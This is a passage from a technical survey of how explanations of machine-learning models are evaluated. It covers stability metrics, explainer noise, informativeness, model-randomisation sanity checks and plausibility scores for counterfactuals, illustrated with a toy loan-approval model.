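The lender's model, *b* − ReLU(*b* − *a*), is small, but ordinary neural networks contain thousands of ReLU units that switch on and off in the same way. Instability also depends on where an input lies. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that SHAP attributions tend to have higher Lipschitz ratios in regions where the classes overlap. A small change to an input there can change the prediction, so some of the instability may accurately reflect the model's behavior.

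### Metrics that take the model into account

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. Their example is a small network trained on points arranged in circles. The network predicts the same class for a point and some slightly altered copies of it, but the computation behind the prediction changes, because the hidden layer represents those copies more like points of the other class.

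Their *relative stability* metrics divide the percentage change in the explanation by some measure of how much else changed:

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max(\Delta,\;\varepsilon_{\min})}$$

The maximum runs over nearby inputs *x′* with the same predicted class, and the small constant *ε*ₘᵢₙ prevents division by zero. Δ is the percentage change in the input for relative input stability, the percentage change in the network's internal representation for relative representation stability, and the change in the raw output score for relative output stability. Despite the names, high values mean the explanation is unstable.

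Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, propose *Local Surrogate Stability* (LSS), which treats the attributions as slopes and uses them to predict the model's output nearby:

$$E_x(z)=f(x)+\phi(x)^{\top}(z-x)$$

For two neighbouring inputs *x* and *x′*, the tester makes one prediction from each for the point *m* halfway between them, and checks whether the predictions agree:

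$$\text{LSS}(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|<\varepsilon}\frac{|E_x(m)-E_{x'}(m)|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

In the lender's case, *m* is at *a* = 0.50. The explanation at 0.49 predicts 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50, and the explanation at 0.51, which gives income no weight, also predicts 0.50. The explanations look completely different but predict the same model output at *m*, so LSS is 0. The constant explanation (3, 3) predicts 0.52 from *a* = 0.49 and 0.47 from *a* = 0.51, so its LSS is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.

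The table below gives scores for this pair of applicants and for a more extreme case, in which the lender uses income below a certain age and savings above it. The applicant in that case is rated 0.2 on income and 0.5 on savings, so a step of 0.02 in rescaled age across the threshold makes the output jump from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Score for one pair of inputs (low is good) | Constant explanation, min(*a*, *b*) | Correct explanation, min(*a*, *b*) | Correct explanation, abrupt switch |
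|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Relative input stability | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Relative representation stability | 0 | 1.4 | depends on the model |
| Relative output stability | 0 | 141 | 4.7 |
| Local Surrogate Stability | 2.5 | 0 | 15 |

(The relative stability formula has no value when an attribution is exactly 0, as here, so these figures divide by the length of the whole explanation instead.)

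All three relative metrics give the constant explanation a perfect score, because an explanation that never changes makes the numerator 0. Relative output stability also does worse than the Lipschitz ratio on min(*a*, *b*), because the output moves by only 0.01 while the model switches from one feature to the other. Relative representation stability handles that case well because one hidden unit drops from 0.01 to 0, which counts as a 100% change. But its result depends on which layer the tester measures, and it requires access to the network's internals.

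LSS is the only one of the five that detects the constant explanation. It fails on the abrupt switch, where two correct sets of slopes must conflict at a point in the middle of a jump. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) describes LSS as rewarding explanations that vary only when the model's output varies, but here both vary and the score is still poor. ReLU networks have no such jumps, so LSS suits them better than it suits decision trees.

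LSS may also measure fidelity more than stability. For a linear model, the LSS of a constant explanation is its distance from the true weights. If *f* = 2*a* + *b*, the constant explanation (2, 1) scores 0 and (0, 1) scores 2. The experiment by Xu-Darme and colleagues also suggests that LSS tracks fidelity. They scored seven established methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, using 50 photographs and 50 slightly altered copies of each. LSS ranked the methods in the same order as a fidelity metric that measures the errors of the same linear predictions.

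The comparison also included Fake-CAM, the heat map that is flat except in one corner. It had a Lipschitz ratio of 0.00 but the worst LSS, at 3.70, while no established method exceeded 0.59. A second dummy, a blob at the centre of every image, had an LSS of 0.61, hardly worse than 0.59. LSS therefore doesn't always clearly separate a real method from an explanation that ignores the image.

The metric can also fail to distinguish real methods from each other. On photographs of Mexican buildings, Ayyar and colleagues report an LSS of 0.0019 for four of their seven methods, whose Lipschitz ratios range from 1.76 to 3.79. This could happen if the attributions are very small, because the linear predictions would then barely depend on them and LSS would mostly measure the change in the model's output, which is the same for every method.

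### Smoothing the explanation instead of correcting it

Agarwal and colleagues compared six attribution methods and a random control on three datasets covering credit risk, bail decisions and income. For each dataset they took 100 test cases and altered each one 50 times. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on relative representation and output stability, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average.

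That result is hard to interpret, because SmoothGrad's averaging by itself lowers the numerator of every relative metric. For the min(*a*, *b*) lender, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both ratings turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into roughly (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and the Lipschitz ratio falls from 71 to 4. The smoothed explanation fairly summarizes how the model treats a wide range of similar applicants, but it is misleading for the applicant at 0.49. It gives savings almost as much credit as income, although a small rise in savings would not change the score.

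A stability score therefore needs a stated scale, because an explanation of what happens within 0.01 of an applicant should change abruptly at the threshold, while one that covers a distance of 0.2 should not.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Users may also want an explanation to survive changes other than a small step in the input. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine five kinds of change in the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). For each kind, the tester makes the change *τ* many times and computes the average distance between the explanations before and after, called the drift:

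$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[d\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(\tau(x))\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \text{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

An ERI of 1 means that the explanation never changed, and a drift of 1 gives an ERI of 0.5. The five versions are:

- **ERI-S** adds small random noise to the input.
- **ERI-R** tests redundant features, such as a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- **ERI-M** compares successive checkpoints of a model during training, or versions trained with different random seeds.
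- **ERI-T** compares neighbouring moments in a sequence, such as hourly electricity demand.
- **ERI-D** compares the average explanation in two slightly different populations.

A tester can average the versions into one number, but Sengupta and colleagues recommend also reporting the lowest, because an average can hide one severe failure.

None of the formulas accounts for whether the model's behaviour changed. The constant explanation gets an ERI of 1 on every version. If noise moves the lender's applicant across the threshold half the time, the correct explanation has a drift of 0.71 and an ERI-S of 0.59. ERI-M also penalises a correct explanation when retraining makes the lender rely on savings instead of income, because the explanation has to change. ERI-D can miss changes altogether. If the explanations for half the applicants change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the rest change the opposite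 way, the average stays at (0.5, 0.5).

ERI-R can penalise explanations that are exact both before and after the change. For example, if a model adds a feature and its copy, both equal to 1, the correct attribution is (1, 1). The main definition drops the copy's attribution, leaving 1, then merges the two features into one with a value of 2, whose correct attribution is 2. The drift between these attributions is 1, so ERI-R is 0.5. Adding the two original attributions before the comparison would have avoided this penalty.

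The experiments cover brain recordings (EEG), movement data from phones, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. The table gives some of the reported drifts for SHAP, for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, and for random attributions:

| Data and method (low drift is good) | Noise | Redundancy | Time | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
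| EEG, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| EEG, SHAP | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| EEG, random | 7.07 | 7.09 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Electricity, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Electricity, SHAP | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, random | 6.36 | 5.65 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that widely used methods have serious reliability failures. The columns for noise and redundancy fit that conclusion, and random attributions score far worse than real ones in both. The columns for drift over time and under model updates do not fit it. Random attributions have the lowest drift in both columns on both datasets, so they count as more reliable than SHAP on those versions of ERI. Attributions redrawn at each moment should drift a lot, which suggests that the calculation did not match the definition. On the movement data, the reported drift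 of SHAP under model updates is −0.29, which is impossible for an average distance and would give an ERI of 1.41 on a scale that ends at 1.

MCIR, an earlier proposal by the same group that adjusts for correlated features, scores best. Its drift is 0 everywhere because the paper sets it to 0 "by construction", so those entries aren't measurements.

In a separate comparison, Sengupta and colleagues tested whether reliable explanations are useful by training a linear model on the features that each explanation ranked highest. Gradient × input had the worst score for reliability over time (ERI-T), 0.21, but its features were the most useful, with an R² of 0.87. A constant explanation had a perfect ERI-T and an R² of about 0. They accept that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for a useful explanation, but the gradient × input result makes it doubtful that reliability over time is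 even necessary.

### Randomness in the explainer

An explanation can also change when neither the input nor the model does. LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the input each time it runs, so two runs for the same applicant give different attributions. This noise doesn't shrink when the tester makes smaller changes to the input. If reruns typically differ by 0.05, comparing two inputs 0.001 apart gives a Lipschitz ratio of about 50 even for a smooth model.

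The amount of noise in SHAP explanations depends on the algorithm. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.000 over ten runs of TreeSHAP, an exact method for decision trees, and 0.007 for KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling. The variance between different models was 0.145, about twenty times the KernelSHAP figure, so sampling noise could not account for most of the disagreement between them. Other SHAP pipelines are noisier. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a confident credit refusal where rerunning the same pipeline on the same model and applicant changed which features ranked highest.

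Repeated runs can separate the two sources of change:

1. Keep the model and the input fixed, and run the explainer many times with different random seeds. All the variation comes from the explainer.
2. Change only the input, or only the model, and reuse the same explainer seeds.
3. Compare the change in step 2 with the variation in step 1, which serves as a noise floor.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses separate seeds for training the model and running the explainer, so a tester can vary either one alone. An exact explainer makes it simpler to isolate the effect of training. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression, so any differences between the paper's SHAP explanations come from the models.

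Accounting for the noise floor, the variation from rerunning an explainer with nothing changed, can reverse a finding about stability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how grouping numerical features into bins affects LIME's attributions. The attributions changed in all six conditions, but the change exceeded the noise floor in only two. Without that comparison, all six changes would normally count as evidence that binning makes LIME unstable. Binning may still have had an effect in the other four conditions, but it was small compared with the noise.

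For step 1, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how well *R* runs agree by averaging the rank correlation *ρ* over every pair of runs:

$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi^{(i)},\phi^{(j)}\bigr)$$

This average doesn't show which parts of the ranking a user can rely on. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run the explainer 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. They then measure how far two features' distributions *p* and *q* overlap:

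$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. An explanation is *k-stable* if every pair of its top *k* features is separated by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9. If the attributions are normally distributed with equal spread, two features need average attributions about 2.7 standard deviations apart to pass. If LIME gives income an average attribution of 0.40 and debt 0.35, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, the gap is 2.5 standard deviations and the distance is 0.88, so their ranking just misses the threshold.

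Conti and colleagues applied this to four small datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was almost free of noise on two of them, and LIME never matched SHAP's *k* on either. On the other two, predicting heart disease and mobile phone prices, LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 36% and 16% of cases, respectively.

A high *k* doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Conti and colleagues point out that a method that always returns the same arbitrary but distinct numbers gets a perfect score, while a faithful method can score low if two features are almost equally important. Reducing the noise can also make an explanation worse. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that summarising SHAP's reference data with k-means clustering made reruns agree more, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data.

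Drawing more samples is a safer way to reduce the noise because it preserves real changes in the model's behaviour. The explanation would still jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at the lender's threshold, however many samples were drawn. Once the noise is gone, the remaining change may come from the model or from a systematic error in the explainer. More reruns can't distinguish the two, so the tester has to query the model on both sides of the jump. If the model causes the jump, raising savings slightly should leave the score unchanged at an income rating of 0.49 and increase it at 0.51.

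## Whether an explanation says anything about the model

Even an exactly correct explanation of one prediction can leave open what the model does elsewhere, so it may still be necessary to query the model at more inputs. *Informativeness* is how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be doing, whereas fidelity requires only that the explanation agree with the model. If a lender explains an applicant's score of 5 by stating that the model's output was 5, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but the applicant learns nothing new.

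### A correct explanation that predicts nothing

Suppose a model multiplies two features, *f* = *a*·*b*, where each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average output is 0. Revealing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0, because the other is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The feature revealed second therefore gets credit for the whole output, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature half.

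| *a* | *b* | Output of *a*·*b* | SHAP value of *a* | SHAP value of *b* | Output of (*a* + *b*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The SHAP values add up to the output in every row, and they also do well on the usual metrics. At (1, 1), with a baseline value of 0, deleting either feature drops the output from 1 to 0, so no other attribution could get a better deletion area. If the features can vary slightly around 1, the Lipschitz ratio is only about 1.

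But *a* = 1 gets a credit of +0.5 when *b* is 1 and −0.5 when *b* is −1. If someone collected every explanation and plotted the average credit for *a* against its value, they would get a flat line at 0. The plot for *b* is the same, so a prediction based on the two plots is 0 for every input, which is always wrong.

A single explanation can fail to distinguish between two different models. For example, the models (*a* + *b*)/2 and *a*·*b* have the same output and the same SHAP values at (1, 1), but their outputs differ at other inputs.

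### A formal definition

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define informativeness by what an explanation rules out. They start from a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three. Learning the output at an input *x*₀ leaves the models in the class that give that output, a set they call *F*<sub>predict</sub>. Learning the explanation as well leaves a smaller or equal set, *F*<sub>explain</sub>, of models that also give that explanation at *x*₀. The explanation is *trivial* if the two sets are the same. It is *informative* if *F*<sub>explain</sub> has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

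$$R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

Here the *x*ᵢ are *n* random inputs, and each *σ*ᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The complexity is high if, for almost any sequence of tosses, some model in the class matches it.

Repeating the output is trivial under this definition, and so is the constant attribution (3, 3), which had a perfect stability score. The gradient of a depth-three decision tree is non-trivial but uninformative. A tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A gradient of 0 rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at *x*₀, and the remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set does.

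Günther and colleagues proved that several common kinds of explanation fail when the class of possible models is large and succeed when it is small. An *anchor*, one of the four kinds below, has two parts: a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above £40,000 and debt below £10,000", and the share of inputs satisfying that rule that get the same class.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
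|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | linear, or a function with bounded gradients that change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |

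The proof for gradients is simple. Altering a differentiable function in a tiny area around *x*₀ can give it any gradient there without changing its output at any other sampled input. SHAP uses outputs from all over the input space, but the SHAP values at *x*₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with *x*₀. A deep enough tree can fit any sample using regions so small that they avoid all of those points.

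A counterfactual is informative for any class of models in the table if it is guaranteed to be the closest input with the desired output. If £45,000 is guaranteed to be the closest income that gets the loan, then the lender refuses every income between £30,000 and £45,000. Practical algorithms don't provide this guarantee because they search for some nearby input with the desired output, so the decisions at £44,000 and £46,000 remain unknown. An anchor without exceptions is also informative for any class, because it specifies the model's decision throughout a region.

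These results are yes-or-no, and an explanation can count as informative while revealing very little. Suppose a user knows that *a* and *b* are each ±1 and that the output lies between −1 and 1. The SHAP explanation of *a*·*b* at (1, 1) then implies that the outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equal. If both are *t*, the output at (−1, −1) is −1 − 2*t*. The explanation is informative because it reduces three unknown outputs to one. But the user still can't tell whether the model computes the product (*t* = −1) or the average of *a* and *b* (*t* = 0), and the output at (−1, −1) could be anything from −1 to 1. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

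The negative results also depend on what the user already knows. They show that the explanation alone gives no reason to think a particular trained network is less erratic than the worst function in its class, but they don't show that the network is that erratic.

### What a stability guarantee adds

Adding a guarantee about the neighbourhood of the input can make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues add two numbers to the gradient at *x*₀: a radius *r*, and a limit *δ* on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They proved that the gradient is informative with these numbers, but not without them, for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. A user can then predict outputs near *x*₀ by following the slope, with an error of at most *δd*²/2 at distance *d*. If *δ* is 2, a prediction 0.1 away is off by no more than 0.01.

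This works because a gradient is the slope of the model's output, so if it hardly changes, the output stays close to a straight line. The guarantee has to hold for every input within the radius, whereas a stability score based on sampled neighbours can miss a jump between them.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) extend the result to SHAP in a follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They show that SHAP values are informative if they come with a region in which each value stays within a small enough tolerance. The values add up to the output, so the output in that region can vary by no more than the sum of the tolerances.

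Even stable SHAP values can mislead someone who wants to know what happens when one feature changes. In a model that predicts heart disease, the SHAP value for age rose with age among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours. But when Günther and colleagues raised that patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of the other features can also change with age, and a plot of the SHAP values for age alone doesn't show those changes.

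The plot is reliable only where the model is close to *additive*, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. A tester can check this by measuring how much a feature's SHAP values vary among cases with the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most *ε* for each of *d* features, some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most *d*²*ε*. For *a*·*b*, the variance is 0.25, so the limit is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The best additive model has exactly this error, because it always predicts 0 while the output is always 1 or −1.

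The paper proposes that explanation providers state such limits on an "explanation card". The advice on one card, for a credit model, is that an applicant save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger sum as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a new job might invalidate it. Nobody has tested whether the cards prevent misreadings.

### Randomising the model

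None of these proofs gives a tester a score for a particular method on a particular network. The best-known practical check is older and looks only for explanations that hardly depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that the heat maps of some popular methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model at all. They proposed two tests:

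1. **Random weights.** Replace the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compare each new heat map with the original.
2. **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its heat maps with those of the properly trained network.

In both tests, a method that depends on what the network has learned should give a very different map. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes back through the ReLU units, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative credit lost its correlation with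 the original almost at once. The outline stayed because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the image visible in the map whatever the network does.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents one response, a modified gradient × input whose map goes almost blank when any single layer of a VGG-19 network is randomized. The bird's outline disappears, but a blank map for the randomized network is no evidence that the map for the trained network is right.

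Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the original results. If a picture contains one centred object, the correct map highlights that object, but the map of an untrained network that merely responds to shapes may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even though the method is not at fault. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for an untrained one. In one task, a network classified pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, by the espresso alone. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

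Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on what the model has learned, and on these tasks the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients. The criticism applies less to ordinary photograph classifiers, where the maps still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Later results also vary with the data and the network. On medical images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that Grad-CAM's maps changed greatly under randomisation, while those from plain gradients, which had passed the test in 2018, hardly changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the size of the change differed between detectors and recommended testing every combination of method and model.

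*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the check into a statistical test for many kinds of explanation, including circuits. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model with random weights could still predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. It proposes running the same analysis on randomised networks and counting only what exceeds their results. The paper calls this a low bar. A trivial explanation that repeats the model's output would pass, since the output changes when the weights do.

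### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much of a model's behaviour someone could reconstruct from its explanations. Their metric automates a test that other researchers run with people or language models as the predictors. For SHAP, it works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for many training cases.
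2. For each feature, sort the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value, average its SHAP values within each bin, and join the averages into a curve *c*ⱼ.
3. Predict the model's output for a new case by reading each curve at that case's feature value and adding the readings to the model's average output.
4. Compare these predictions with the model's real outputs on unseen cases.

In symbols, the predictor is

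$$g(x)=\bar f+\sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

The score is *R*², calculated as for LIME's local model but with every case weighted equally. A score of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The lending model that doubles income and subtracts debt scores 1, apart from small errors due to binning. The model *a*·*b* scores 0, although its SHAP values add up just as exactly.

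Using curves matters because averaging the total SHAP credit of similar cases to predict a new one would not test how the credit is divided among the features. Each total is always the output minus the base value, so the prediction would be the same under any division. Even invented attributions would score well if they had the right totals.

Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods on 13 real datasets with four types of model. Two of the methods were SHAP and LIME, and the other two produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's outputs. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in a feature, measuring each change only in cases where the feature already has a similar value. As a control, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them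 to the wrong feature values.

| Method | *R*², intact curves | *R*², shuffled curves | *R*², intact curves with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Every method's score falls below 0 when its curves are shuffled, so the score depends on the content of the explanation. (Selbæk and Hammer also use gradually damaged curves to test other metrics.) LIME's score falls least because its curves are flatter, and wrong curves lower the score less when they are flat. Giving each curve a fitted weight (last column) raises LIME's score by 0.222 and SHAP's by only 0.025, so LIME's flat curves have roughly the right shapes but the wrong scale.

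A second control weakens the results. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's outputs within bins of each feature, without using any explanation, and fitted weights to the resulting curves. This scored 0.781, which is above LIME's 0.762 and only 0.042 below SHAP, contrary to their statement that it loses to every explanation method. So with fitted weights, plotting the model's average output against each feature is enough to get most of the score.

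A low score can mean either that the explanation is poor or that no sum of curves could reproduce the model. To tell these cases apart, Selbæk and Hammer use the score of the PDP curves, called the additive *R*², as a reference. They proved that when the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best additive description of a model. For *a*·*b* the additive *R*² is 0, so SHAP's score of 0 is the best any additive explanation could get.

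The proof fails when features depend on each other, as they nearly always do in real data. In 48% of the comparisons on the real datasets, another method scored higher than the supposed ceiling. The ranking of the methods also changes. SHAP scored slightly lower than PDP on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the 13 real datasets, it scored 0.096 higher than PDP and did better on 12.

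This can happen in a variant of *a*·*b* where the features vary continuously around 0 and are almost always equal, so the output is close to *a*². PDP pairs each value of *a* with every value of *b* in the data. The values of *b* average to 0, so PDP's curve is flat and its score is 0. SHAP averages only over cases that occur, in which *b* nearly equals *a*, so its two curves each follow half of *a*² and together score close to 1.

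The SHAP curve can score this high without showing what happens when *a* changes alone. If *b* stays at 1, switching *a* from 1 to −1 drops the output from 1 to −1, but the curve has the same height at both values of *a*, which suggests that the switch makes no difference. The metric measures how well the curves predict cases like those in the data, while an applicant who wants to change one thing about an application needs to know how that change alone would affect the output.

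The metric also can't reward an explanation for conveying an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the original *a*·*b*, the output is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ, which no pair of separate curves can express. A single surface over both features would reproduce the model exactly. But a model with 40 features has 780 pairs, and choosing which to include would require fitting to the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer avoid such fitting so that the score reflects the explanation alone.

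## Plausibility of counterfactuals

Validity and proximity, the usual scores for counterfactuals, together favour the smallest change that gives the desired output. Neither requires the changed input to describe a person or house that could exist.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with 2 rooms but makes no sense. They also compare two counterfactuals for a recording of electrical activity in the brain. One is a real recording from the other class, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. The other comes from an optimiser that minimises distance, and its distance is 3.88. The second scores better on proximity, even though it contains a sudden spike that makes it off-distribution.

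### Distance to real cases

Plausibility metrics compare the counterfactual with real data. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus half their debt is at least £28,000. It refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, written (30, 20) in thousands. Its files hold three approved applicants, at (50, 10), (52, 15) and (55, 12), and three refused ones, at (35, 21), (36, 20) and (37, 22).

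Candidate A, (38, 20), raises the applicant's income by £8,000 and just reaches the threshold. Candidate B, (49, 12), raises income by £19,000 and cuts debt by £8,000. Both are valid. If distance is the sum of the changes, A has a proximity of 8 and B has 27. A scores much better on proximity, but nobody in the files who got a loan had finances like A's.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, measure *implausibility* as the average distance from the counterfactual *x′* to a sample *X*⁺ of real cases in the desired class:

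$$\text{impl}(x')=\frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+}\text{dist}(x',x)$$

A is 22, 19 and 25 away from the three approved applicants, an average of 22. B is 3, 6 and 6 away, an average of 5, so the ranking of the two reverses.

Some plausibility metrics average a counterfactual's distance to many real cases, because the single nearest one might be an outlier. But averaging works only if the class forms one compact group. If the approved cases are spread evenly around a ring of radius 1, the empty centre is at a straight-line distance of 1 from all of them, while a point on the ring is about 1.27 from the others on average. The metric then rates the centre as more plausible than any real case, even though no real case is near it.

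*Closeness* avoids this by averaging only over the *k* nearest training cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that accepts neighbours from any class. With *k* = 3, A scores 3 and B scores 5. A again ranks ahead of B because it closely resembles people the lender refused.

The *trust score* takes the classes into account. It compares the average distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class with the same average for the nearest other class:

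$$\text{TrustScore}(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

A scores 3/22 ≈ 0.14 and B scores 22/5 = 4.4, where higher is better. A's low trust score can mean that the model is wrong to approve A, or only that A lies near the boundary between the classes, as the closest counterfactuals always do.

The *oracle score* uses a second model instead of distances. It multiplies the probability that the explained model assigns to the desired class by the probability that an independently trained model assigns to the same class. If the lender's model gives A a 90% chance of approval and the other model gives it 30%, the score is 0.27. This works only if the two models make different mistakes, because a nonsensical input still scores high if both models assign the desired class a high probability.

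Every distance also depends on how the tester weighs one feature against another. The sums above count £1,000 of debt the same as £1,000 of income, and there is no obvious way to weigh a change in income against a change in marital status. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which distance best matches how far apart people judge two cases to be.

### Density, outliers and reconstruction error

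Another option is to estimate how common inputs like the counterfactual are. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, does this with a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that learns to reshape a simple bell-shaped distribution into the distribution of the data, so that the density can be computed at any point. The score is the logarithm of the counterfactual's density within the desired class, and higher is better. It has no absolute meaning because it depends on the units of the data. For example, recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds lowers it by about 6.9.

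The benchmark confirms that proximity and plausibility conflict. CADEX, which looks for small changes, produced the closest counterfactuals, but they could fall in low-density regions. Counterfactuals from PPCEF and CCHVAE had high densities. However, PPCEF uses a normalizing flow to find counterfactuals, so the benchmark scores it on something close to its own objective. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn of the same problem with distances. They note that using the same flawed distance to generate and score counterfactuals can give highly misleading results.

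Measuring plausibility by density also treats rare cases as if they were unrealistic. Asemota and Hooker (2024) point out in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* that if a model uses ethnicity, density is likely to be higher around the majority, which can give people from minorities worse explanations.

The *local outlier factor* (LOF), an anomaly detection method from 2000, partly corrects for this by comparing densities locally. It divides the average density around the counterfactual's nearest neighbours by the density around the counterfactual. A value near 1 is normal, and a value well above 1 indicates an outlier. A small, tight group of unusual people can therefore get a normal score. Using two neighbours and only the approved applicants as reference data, A scores 2.9 and B scores 1.0. When the refused applicants are included, both score 1.0, because A fits in among them. A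 paper that reports LOF therefore also needs to report which reference data it used.

An autoencoder trained on real data should reconstruct realistic inputs well and strange ones badly, so the tester measures the error:

$$\text{error}(x')=\|x'-\text{AE}(x')\|^2$$

An unrealistic counterfactual can still have a low reconstruction error. For example, a linear autoencoder that compresses income and debt into one number perfectly reconstructs every point on one straight line, including points with an income a hundred times higher than anyone's.

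Sokol and colleagues propose measuring plausibility by how much several plausible models disagree. They take an ensemble of *m* models, where *hᵢ* is the class probabilities from model *i* and *H* is entropy, a measure of how undecided a set of probabilities is:

$$EU(x')=H\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_i h_i(x')\Bigr)-\frac1m\sum_i H\bigl(h_i(x')\bigr)$$

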